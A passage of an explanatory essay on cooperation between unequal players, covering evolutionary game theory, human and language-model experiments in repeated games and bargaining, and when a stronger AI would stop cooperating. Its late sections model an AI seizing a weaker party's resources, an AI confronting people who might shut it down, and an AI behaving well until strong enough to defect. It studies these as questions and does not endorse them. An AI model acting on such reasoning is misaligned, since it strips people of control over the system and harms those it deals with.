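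This protects learners only in the worst cases. The planner may still find a profitable sequence, even if it is far from the best one, and Deng and colleagues' guarantee still holds. Planning is easy in zero-sum games, because the planner can choose its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in every round and its average payoff will approach the best possible.

A learner may also be able to resist a planner that has to study it first. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that accepts limited regret to counter a planner's attempts to explore.

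Both players can try to influence what the other learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studies this in agents built on large language models. If both players shape each other by extortion, each insisting on three times the other's gain, neither gains anything, because the only payoffs that satisfy both rules are 1 and 1. Press and Dyson point out that two players who understand these rules can do better. Each can set the other's payoff at 3, and neither then gains by defecting, because neither controls its own payoff.

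### When the slower species does better

Biologists have studied the same question in species that evolve at different rates. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued that when two species depend on each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to end up with more of the benefits. This advantage grows if the populations are structured, so that individuals don't all mix freely. In a contest between a predator and its prey, by contrast, rapid evolution should help, because the species that falls behind suffers.

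Their model also applies to strategies that spread by imitation. Suppose many shops deal with many agents, and on each side the more profitable strategies gradually replace the others. In every deal, each side either demands the better terms or concedes them. The shop's payoff comes first:

| | Agent concedes | Agent demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop demands** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Shop concedes** | k, k | 1, 2 |

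A shop gets a higher payoff by demanding if fewer than (2 − k)/(3 − k) of the agents demand, and the same threshold applies to an agent facing the shops.

Let k be 1.5, which puts the threshold at one-third, and suppose half of each side demands at the start. Everyone then does better by conceding, so both sides begin to shift toward it. The agents adapt faster, and soon nearly all of them concede. The shops have hardly changed by then, and they now do better by demanding. The shops end up with 2 each and the agents with 1 each.

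If k is 0.5, the threshold is 60%. From the same starting point, demanding now has the higher payoff for both sides. The agents settle on demanding first and the shops have to concede, so the faster side now gets 2.

Adapting quickly is a disadvantage when the first thing a player learns is to concede. If the agents adapt almost instantly and every starting mix is equally likely, the shops get their preferred outcome with probability 1/(3 − k), which is 67% when k is 1.5 and 40% when k is 0.5. The slower side therefore has the advantage only if k is greater than 1, that is, if two players who both concede do better than one who concedes alone.

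A companion chapter by Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), also titled *The Red King Effect*, explains the slow side's advantage as a form of commitment. A species that evolves slowly can't back down in time, so its partner has to adjust. The grocer had a similar advantage in the earlier game with a deadline. She could hold out for her own file format because she had fewer chances to change her mind.

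A group can also adapt faster because it has more practice dealing with the other group. *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King* applies the model to minorities and majorities. If a minority makes up 10% of a population that mixes at random, its members have 90% of their encounters with the majority, while majority members have only 10% of theirs with the minority. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority faster than the majority learns to deal with the minority, and this can leave the minority with the worse bargain.

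The slower side may lose its advantage when more than two individuals interact at once, according to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that adding rewards to the model can shift the advantage from the faster species to the slower one, or the reverse. Unequal rewards or group sizes can also give one species a larger share even when both evolve at the same rate.

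### What counts as fast?

Bergstrom and Lachmann gave each population a single rate of change. A real species can evolve faster because it has shorter generations, more frequent mutations, a larger population or stronger selection. Selection is stronger when differences in payoff have more effect on which strategies spread. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) varied these four factors one at a time. They also let the populations evolve for much longer, so that rare mutations could move them from one stable outcome to another.

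Butterflies illustrate two kinds of interaction, one in which the species' interests are opposed and one in which they partly align. If an edible species copies the warning pattern of a poisonous one, the poisonous species benefits from changing its pattern, and the edible species then benefits from copying the new one. Two poisonous species both benefit from sharing a pattern because predators have only one to learn, but each might do better if the other is the one to change.

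The table shows which side did better. Where there are two entries, the first is for the short run and the second for the long run.

| What makes one side faster | Opposed interests | Shared interests, k = 0.5 | Shared interests, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Faster | Faster, then neither | Slower, then neither |
| More mutation | Neither, then faster | Neither | Neither |
| Stronger selection | Faster | Faster, then slower | Slower, then faster |
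| Larger population | Faster | Faster, then slower | Slower, then faster |

Being faster is never a disadvantage when interests are opposed. When interests are shared, the short-run results match Bergstrom and Lachmann's. In the long run, however, shorter generations and more mutation no longer matter, because a population that moves more readily into its preferred outcome also leaves it more readily.

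Weaker selection still matters in the long run, because one stable outcome can replace the other only after strategies that lower payoffs spread by chance on one side. This happens more easily when selection is weak. If k is small, the change usually begins when the side with the worse terms starts to demand, even though demanding yields no payoff at first. A population under weak selection makes this move more often, so it spends more time with the better terms. If k is large, the change usually begins when the side with the better terms starts to concede, so weak selection makes a population more likely to give up its advantage.

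These effects can be large. In one case with k at 0.8 and 100 individuals on each side, raising one side's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 reduced its time with the better terms, relative to the other side's, by 30%. But reaching the long run may take 1,000 to 10,000 generations, even with 50 individuals on each side. In large populations under strong selection, it may take so long that only the short-run results matter.

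A shorter generation is the closest match to an agent that learns the same way as its partner, but faster. In Veller and colleagues' model, it has no lasting effect on who gets more of a shared benefit. A player's sensitivity to payoff differences matters much more.

### Slow hosts and fast guests

The slow side's advantage also explains how extortion could evolve. Against a partner that always cooperates, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns 3.73, but it could earn 5 by always defecting. An extortioner that adapts will therefore be tempted to defect too often, and its partner will then stop cooperating.

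Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). The hosts and symbionts played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each side got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. All of them cooperated at first, but when hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting.

When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they exploited the hosts at first. But the hosts gradually evolved extortion strategies, and the symbionts responded to each host's strategy by cooperating. The hosts ended up with more than 2 each and the symbionts with almost nothing. This more than tenfold difference comes from one typical run, so its direction is more informative than its size. The extortion lasted because the hosts changed too slowly to give in to the temptation to defect every time.

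Extortion did badly when the simulation had a single population, unless that population was very small. As extortioners succeeded, they became more common and met one another more often, and two extortioners earn nothing from each other.

### More strategies to choose from

A more capable learner can usually consider more strategies, but this doesn't always help it. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, simulated players with three levels of memory. The simplest players cooperated with a fixed probability, reactive players could respond to their partner's last move, and those with the most memory could respond to both players' last moves.

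Two players adapted to each other by trial and error. At each step, one of them tried a random strategy from those available to it and was likely to keep it if it paid more than the old one. Cooperating cost a player c and gave the partner 1. With c at 0.2, the average payoffs were:

| Pairing | Player with more memory | Player with less memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both last moves against partner's last move | 0.38 | 0.40 |
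| Both last moves against no memory | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Partner's last move against no memory | 0.25 | 0.14 |

At every cost c from 0.1 to 0.9, reactive players beat players with no memory and players who remembered both moves. When c was 0.5 or higher, players who remembered both moves also lost to players with no memory. When payoffs only weakly affected which strategies players kept, players with no memory beat the other two kinds.

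Schmid and colleagues explain that a player who remembers less has fewer strategies to choose from and so more quickly finds the ones that defect, which is an advantage when cooperation is hard to establish. But two players who both remember more earn more together than two who both remember less, so the choice of how much to remember is itself a social dilemma, in which each player may gain by remembering less.

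These players search at random, so every extra strategy gives them more to search through. A player able to work out the consequences in advance could ignore the strategies that don't help. The simulations are therefore better evidence about learning by trial and error than about intelligence in general.

### Fast replies under a slow rule

Fast adaptation helps the agent when its interests are opposed to the grocer's, as in matching pennies, and when the first side to demand better terms gets them. It can hurt the agent when both can gain by cooperating, the grocer keeps her terms fixed, and the agent simply moves towards whatever earns it the most under them. Suppose the agent's owners retrain it every night to increase its recent profits, while the grocer keeps the same extortionate rule for years. If the agent can discover through training how she responds to different strategies, it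 will learn to cooperate, and she will get the larger share.

But a fast agent doesn't have to change its strategy quickly. It can reply to every move within a second under a rule that its owners revise once a year, as the fast firm does in coercive pricing. The grocer can keep her rule fixed too, but she can't speed up her replies. If the agent can plan, it may also refuse her terms, hoping she will change them. Her advantage over a fast learner lasts only as long as the agent believes she won't change her terms, and the same was true of the simple machine that blackmailed an unlimited player.

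## What happens when unequal players meet in experiments?

In most of the experiments so far, the players were much alike. Other researchers have deliberately put unequal players together by mixing people with high and low scores on an intelligence test, pairing people with language models, and letting stronger models bargain with weaker ones. The weaker side usually managed to cooperate or reach a deal, but how much it lost varied widely from game to game.

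### Mixing people with high and low test scores

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports an experiment with 214 people at the University of Heidelberg. Participants had 30 minutes to complete 36 visual patterns, a common measure of reasoning ability. They returned two days later to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. About half played only with people from their own half of the score distribution, and the rest played in mixed groups. The lower scorers had an average IQ of about 96 and the higher scorers about 111. The researchers didn't tell anyone how they had formed the groups, and only one participant guessed that intelligence had something to do with the grouping.

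In each round, both players earned 48 if they cooperated and 25 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. Otherwise the game ended and everyone started a new one with a different partner, for up to 42 games. With these payoffs, grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 0.08, so in theory cooperation was very easy to sustain.

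The averages below come from an earlier version of the study, *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2020). We calculated the earnings in mixed groups from its tables.

| | Cooperation rate | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scorers, separate | 56% | 36.7 |
| Higher scorers, separate | 88% | 44.5 |
| Lower scorers, mixed | 80% (both groups together) | 42.0 |
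| Higher scorers, mixed | 80% (both groups together) | 43.1 |

Mixing raised the lower scorers' earnings by 5.3 a round and cost the higher scorers 1.4, so the participants as a whole did better.

Test scores made no significant difference to what people did in the first round, and the groups' cooperation rates diverged only as people gained experience. People whose earlier partners had opened with cooperation were more likely to open with it themselves. Lower scorers in mixed groups met more of these partners than lower scorers who played only with each other, so they learned sooner that cooperation was worthwhile. In the first 20 games, the lower scorers who played only with each other cooperated 22 percentage points less than the mixed groups, and they never closed the gap.

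The higher scorers earned less in mixed groups mainly because their partners took time to learn. In the first 20 games, groups made up only of higher scorers cooperated 10 points more than the mixed groups and earned 2.5 more a round. After that, the differences were no longer significant.

### Why mistakes make people less forgiving

Mixing also made the higher scorers less likely to cooperate in the round after a partner cheated them, compared with higher scorers in separate groups. The lower scorers showed no such change.

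Proto and colleagues attribute this to mistakes. To carry out even a simple strategy, a player has to notice what the partner did, remember what the strategy requires next, and choose that action. They worked out which strategy best fitted each person's choices and counted the choices that didn't fit. In separate groups, lower scorers chose the wrong action an estimated 7.1% of the time and higher scorers 2.8%. In mixed groups the rates were 4.2% and 3.3%, so the lower scorers became more careful, perhaps because their partners punished them more readily.

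Frequent mistakes make harsh strategies more attractive. Suppose your partner uses tit for tat, and anyone using tit for tat sometimes loses track of whether to cooperate or defect next. With the Heidelberg payoffs, the average payoffs per round are:

| Chance of losing track | You use tit for tat | You always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.0 | 31.3 |
| 25% | 39.2 | 35.9 |
| 40% | 37.8 | 38.8 |

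Mistakes break up cooperation between two players who both want it, and sometimes let a constant defector escape punishment. At an error rate of 40%, defecting earns more than cooperating. The participants' average error rates were mostly below 10%, which fits the modest change in their behaviour.

People react differently to mistakes that aren't their partner's fault. Proto and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the experimenter sometimes changed a player's move at random. Participants in those experiments became more forgiving, possibly because punishing a partner could not prevent the random changes.

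An agent that deals with many error-prone people might therefore learn to punish quickly, and the grocer could lose the agent's cooperation over one mistake. She can easily avoid such mistakes by using a short program, which can play tit for tat without losing track, however intelligent its opponent is.

The experiment gives much less evidence about whether clever players exploit less clever ones. The higher scorers didn't know whom they were facing, and cheating a cooperator raised their payoff only from 48 to 50. In the mixed groups they earned just 1.1 more per round than the lower scorers. The result might have been quite different in a game with more to gain from cheating, or one in which the stronger players could identify the weaker ones.

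### Who lets whom down when people play machines?

When a person plays against a machine, the person may exploit the machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an experiment by Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people played one-off games with an AI or with another person. They cooperated less with the AI and felt less guilt about taking advantage of it. Distrust can't explain this, because they expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human.

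Unlike a one-off game, a repeated game gives a machine the chance to retaliate. Crandall and colleagues (2018) studied repeated games between people and a learning algorithm, and found that being good at learning was not enough to secure cooperation. When the algorithm could also send pre-written messages, mutual cooperation roughly doubled and reached the level of two people playing together. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. They can still help two players settle on cooperation when each would otherwise have to guess what the other expects.

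Anwar and Georgalos tested whether the same is true of a modern language model. They had 234 people at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 and mutual defection paid each 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, well above the grim trigger threshold of 35%. The AI started every game with no memory of earlier ones.

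| Partner | Messages | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 45% |
| AI | One chat before each game | 72 | 81% |
| AI | A chat before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Person | A chat before every round | 54 | 69% |

One conversation was enough, and further ones added almost nothing, probably because cooperation needed so little repair. The AI opened with cooperation in at least about nine out of ten games, whether or not it could talk, and it rarely defected first.

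The human player usually ended cooperation. Without messages, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those games. This was a mistake, because the AI's play looked most like tit for tat, against which a player who always cooperates can expect 150 points a game and one who always defects only 105. Yet constant defection best described the play of 40% of the participants who couldn't chat. They improved with practice, and mutual cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

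The AI was also slower to forgive than the people. In the games without chat, it punished almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about six cases out of ten it kept defecting until the game ended. A person who tested it by defecting once could lose most of the benefit of that game.

### Trusting the machine too much

People who could chat before every round seem to have used different strategies against the AI than against another person. Tit for tat best described 40% of those who faced a person and none of those who faced the AI, while unconditional cooperation best described 15% and 40%, respectively. If these estimates are right, many people stopped guarding against betrayal once they had talked to the AI, and a less honest AI could have taken advantage of them.

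But the evidence for this is weak. Unconditional cooperation and tit for tat differ only after somebody has defected, and in the games where people chatted with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. The difference in unconditional cooperation was also not quite statistically significant.

Players nearly always kept their promises to cooperate as long as the other did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the empty threats to the human participants, but their figures combine both sides' messages. In the games with a chat before every round, people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats, so most of the empty threats must have been the AI's.

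The evidence for a difference between human and AI partners is weaker than the evidence for an effect of chatting. Participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who chatted with another person were in Birmingham. The researchers also allowed 120 seconds for each chat with the AI, compared with 40 seconds with a person, because the AI's replies were slow to arrive, so this was hardly a test of a faster partner. The sessions without chat were in Birmingham too, but a difference between two student populations is unlikely to explain a jump from 45% to 81%.

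### Do language models cooperate for the same reason?

If a language model cooperates for some reason other than fear of losing future cooperation, we can learn little from its cooperation about whether reciprocity works.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and several small models played with fixed partners and with shuffled ones. People cooperated less with shuffled partners, as the theory predicts, at 28.5% compared with 56.1%. The models showed little or no such drop. The largest was from 93% to 88%, in Google's Gemma. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners, at 50% compared with 28%.

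Anwar and Georgalos cite similar results for two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither adjusted much to the chance of another round, although GPT-4 did respond to what its partner had done and could be very unforgiving after a single defection.

These models may cooperate mostly because their training has made them cooperative, which is good for their partners while it lasts. But the grocer couldn't rely on her threat to stop cooperating if the agent gives little weight to the future, and she couldn't assume that the next version would behave the same way. These are also older or smaller models, and a system trained to maximise its long-run earnings might behave much more like the players in the theory.

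### How much does a weaker bargaining agent lose?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the models' ability, which the researchers in the GPT-5.2 experiments didn't do. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, they had nine language models bargain over the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The talks could last up to 30 rounds.

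To measure what a weaker agent loses, the study used two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, as the baseline, then replaced one copy with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Paid 2% more | Received 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paid 2% more | Received 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Paid 1% more | Received 7% less |

The comparison covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the most expensive products dominate the averages. It also understates the sellers' losses, because a seller must cover its wholesale cost. If a product costs 80 and normally sells for 100, a 14% price cut reduces the profit by 70%. Across all the negotiations, DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 earned 13 times as much.

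Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the larger versions also tended to get better prices in both roles.

Weaker models were generally still able to reach agreements. As sellers, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model closed more deals than average, but on poor terms. OpenAI's o3 was among the best at holding out for a high price, but closed fewer deals than average. The clearest failures to agree involved weak buyers with small budgets. Some of them kept requesting a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until time ran out.

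### Accepting less than nothing

Even the weakest bargainer here can secure its minmax payoff by walking away, but the weaker models sometimes accepted deals that left their owners worse off than no deal. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below wholesale cost in 7.9%, although it had been instructed to reject such deals. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%.

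Some buyers even paid more than the listed retail price, though a simple comparison of the two prices would have been enough reason to refuse. Overpaying often began when the seller asked about the buyer's budget. The instructions told buyers not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did, and the seller then raised its price to match.

The minmax payoff therefore protects a player only if that player reliably refuses deals worth less than it. The grocer could get more protection from a simple program that blocks any purchase over her budget than from a somewhat better negotiator.

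### Did the losing side notice?

For one week in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in an office marketplace. Each agent had $100 to spend and instructions based on a short interview with its owner. Nobody could step in once trading began.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

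In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. To compare prices, Anthropic looked at 161 items that had sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are between 12% and 13% of the average price, which was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

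The owners didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model they had used, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. If they had all chosen by coin toss, Opus would have won by at least that margin about 17% of the time.

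These people had more information than most customers would, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. But each market gave them a different mix of purchases and sales, and someone might reasonably prefer a bicycle to a slightly better price on a lamp. We suggested earlier that the grocer could protect herself by comparing her results with what an honest partner would deliver. Project Deal suggests that this works only if she can compare similar deals, and that she could easily miss a 12% loss if she can't.

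Telling a weaker agent to bargain harder didn't make up for its weakness. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, and buyers who gave them didn't pay significantly less. Sellers who gave them did get higher prices, but mainly because they had asked for more in their interviews.

### Why a better model doesn't take everything

A stronger agent may understand its partner well and still fail to profit from that understanding. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models bargain over deals with several parts, so each side could concede what mattered less to it in return for what mattered more. Models with information about the other side's preferences described them accurately and early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often used the information to offer what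 the other side wanted without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers influenced the final agreement more than either side's priorities did.

This result reflects a gap between predicting another player's moves and knowing how to use the prediction. In matching pennies, a player who can predict the other's next move knows at once how to respond. Bargaining takes more planning, and the models Cosentino and colleagues tested weren't good at it. Training that rewarded helpfulness may also have made them accommodating. Later models may not have either limitation.

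The division can also depend on which side has the better agent. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the choice of seller mattered much more than the choice of buyer. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with a 14.9-point variation across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,049 games in which one agent held something and another asked for it. Every agent played both roles against every other, so the researchers could separate each side's influence on how much changed hands. The agent that received the request had more influence. A weak agent that holds something valuable may therefore be fairly safe if it tends to refuse, even when the agent asking is much more persuasive. The grocer's sales records are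 valuable in this way until she hands them over.

### What the tests leave out

The gaps in these experiments are all small compared with the one between the grocer and an agent that thinks a thousand times faster. The two groups in Heidelberg differed by about 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, and Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were both current models from the same company. We can't simply scale up the results because, as with finite automata, a small loss across a small gap doesn't rule out a very large loss across a big one.

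The stakes were also low. In the games with GPT-5.2, a participant who cheated a cooperative partner gained 7 points, worth 56 pence if that game was the one the researchers paid for. Half of the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues involved expensive houses, but the sales weren't real. An agent that behaves well when little is at stake might not do so when it could gain something it wants badly, and people may also be more careful when they have more to lose.

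The bargaining experiments also leave out reciprocity, because each deal stood alone and a buyer who had overpaid couldn't take its business elsewhere next time. The repeated games allowed retaliation, but each player saw every move, so neither could hide a defection, and neither could find a move that wasn't on the list. None of these experiments combines a much stronger player with a long relationship and imperfect monitoring, which is the grocer's situation.

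These studies also don't separate speed from skill. In the repeated games, both players chose once per round, so the faster one had to wait. The bargaining models took turns, and the software in Project Deal called on agents in random order, so thinking faster didn't give any agent extra moves. Friedman and Oprea varied speed, but for both players at once. The pricing studies compared fast and slow companies that also differed in other ways.

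Researchers could separate the effects of speed and skill by first pairing copies of the same model and letting one act a hundred times for each move by the other. They could then pair a strong model with a weak one at equal speed, and then give the strong one the extra moves too. In each experiment, they could record how long cooperation lasted and how the players divided the gains, to see whether speed and skill affect these outcomes differently.

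## When does the stronger side stop needing the weaker?

Reciprocity works only while both players expect to keep dealing with each other. A much stronger agent that trades with a grocer, for example, might be able to end the arrangement by taking the grocer's records, customers and premises and running the shop itself.

We can describe this choice with a simple model of our own. Suppose the agent gains v a year from cooperating with the grocer, compared with doing without her, and discounts the future at a rate of r. It could instead try to take her resources, which are worth W to it. The attempt costs K, succeeds with probability p, and ends cooperation whether or not it succeeds. Cooperating is at least as good for the agent if

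v/r ≥ pW − K.

If v is 1 and r is 5% a year, continued cooperation is worth 20. If W is 100 and K is 30, the agent keeps cooperating until its chance of success passes one half. Changing one figure at a time moves that limit:

| Change | Chance of success above which taking pays |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The agent no longer gains from cooperating (v = 0) | 30% |
| The attempt costs nothing (K = 0) | 20% |
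| The resources are worth twice as much (W = 200) | 25% |
| The attempt costs 80 (K = 80) | Never pays |

If v and K are both zero, any chance of success is enough.

Patience can undermine cooperation here, although it usually helped in the earlier models. Suppose the resources would bring the agent w a year forever, so W is w/r. The condition becomes v ≥ pw − rK, and a patient agent gives less weight to the one-off cost of taking the resources. With w at 5, the highest p that meets the condition is 50% at a discount rate of 5%, but only 26% at a rate of 1%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) derives a related condition for an AI that people might shut down. The AI gains by confronting them if the one-time cost of doing so is below a threshold that depends on its patience and the risk of shutdown.

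The agent may also do better by waiting. If its chance of success is 50% now and will be 90% next year, an attempt now is worth 20, while a year of cooperation followed by an attempt is worth about 58. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do once it is stronger.

Much of the argument about whether a very powerful AI would go on cooperating with people is a disagreement about one of these quantities.

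### Creatures that can't fight back

In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among people, so weak in body and mind that they could never stop people from taking their possessions or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the "laws of humanity" would require people to treat them gently, but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people allowed it.

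Hume believed that rules of justice and property exist because they are useful, and the stronger side would gain nothing from restraining itself toward creatures too weak to resist. *Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, but neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, describes the missing condition as a rough equality of power.

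A weaker player's usefulness gives it bargaining power only if it can refuse to work. In our model, the agent loses v when it takes the grocer's resources, because she stops working with it. Usefulness doesn't protect Hume's creatures, because people could take whatever they wanted from them and still order them to work.

Hume also doubted that kindness could reliably replace justice. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they then abandoned humanity as well as justice. The stronger side can therefore do great harm by overestimating its advantage.

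### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that we would gain a great deal if we could. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects, look for smoke inside walls, or leave our kitchens when asked. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for $5 worth of sugar. For that price it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

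Grace thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay for it. AI systems can talk to us, so the comparison fails on this point.

A shared language may not be enough. Grace notes that ants might also lack the concepts, memory or stable identity needed to keep an agreement. People could have a milder version of this problem with an AI whose work they don't understand, much as the grocer couldn't recognise some kinds of defection.

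Communication also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side has anything useful to offer. Ants can do things that people can't, but Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She adds that this might happen long after AI becomes very powerful, and that even an unskilled creature can be useful by moving out of the way. But in our model, K limits what the weaker side can charge for moving. If removing an ants' nest costs $20, the ants can't charge more than $20 to leave, and cheaper removal would lower that limit.

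### Being worse at everything and still useful

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage gives a more general reason why a weak partner might stay useful. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as it isn't better by the same factor at everything.

MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay written in 2024 by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example with two imaginary countries:

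| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both get what they wanted, but Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Sylvania is slower at both jobs, but it is less far behind at making hot dogs, so Freedonia saves time by trading buns for them.

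By the same reasoning, people could still have work to do even if AI were better at everything. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees the weaker side much less than this argument implies.

### Trade compared with taking

The example shows that Freedonia gains more from trading with Sylvania than from leaving it alone, but not whether Freedonia could gain even more by taking Sylvania's land. MIRI points out in its essay that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses were still useful after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay. Europeans traded with Native Americans for furs and deerskins for centuries but still took most of their land.

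A common reply is that a superintelligent AI would have the rest of the solar system and wouldn't need the Earth. Hume made a similar point about property. If everything were so plentiful that anyone could get an equally good object by stretching out a hand, nobody would have a reason to take someone else's. In the model, such abundance would make W zero.

MIRI's essay disputes this for an AI that always has a use for more energy. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that collected all the rest would give up about the same share of its income by leaving that light alone as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. The agent compares W with what it would lose by taking the resources, so its total wealth doesn't enter the condition. Trading for the light would also require that the AI have no easier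 way to get what we offer, just as Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere.

### Wages too low to live on

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. A Sylvanian can make one hot dog in an hour. Freedonia could make its own in the time it takes to bake 2.25 buns, so it will never pay more than 2.25 buns for one. A Sylvanian with free land may live well enough on that. But if Freedonia could use the same land to bake a thousand buns an hour, no Sylvanian could afford the rent.

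The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs, but he accepts an exception. According to the description in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), the exception is that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

Some people may do much better than others. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every skill if their advantage in coordinating others is valuable enough. One simulation starts with ten units of skilled workers and one of coordinators. As AI improves, both groups' wages fall, and the skilled workers leave employment. The coordinators move to teams of AIs, where they still earn more than they could elsewhere.

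*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will remain useful for checking AI's work and deciding what it should aim for, but calls this advantage "strictly provisional". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly expects comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term, but not once AI becomes effective and cheap enough. People might always keep some comparative advantage, but it could be worth almost nothing.

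### Waiting for a slow partner

Ricardo's arithmetic counts hours of work but not hours of waiting. Suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at making both products. The ratio between the times it needs to make each one stays the same, so the same trade still saves labour on both sides. But Freedonia now saves only 3.6 seconds of work and has to wait 15 hours for Sylvania's hot dogs.

Waiting does Freedonia little harm if it can do other work in the meantime and doesn't need the hot dogs soon. An agent with thousands of jobs in progress could send a few of them to people and collect the results the next day. It would have much more reason to avoid people if each step of its work depended on the previous one, because one slow step would delay all the later ones.

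*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows how grouping steps together can overturn comparative advantage. In its model, a job is a series of steps. Even if a person has the comparative advantage at one step, it may be best to let AI do it along with the steps before and after, because doing them as a block saves time. Once AI has taken over a step, improvements in AI's reliability at the neighbouring steps never return that step to a person.

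### How useful is useful enough?

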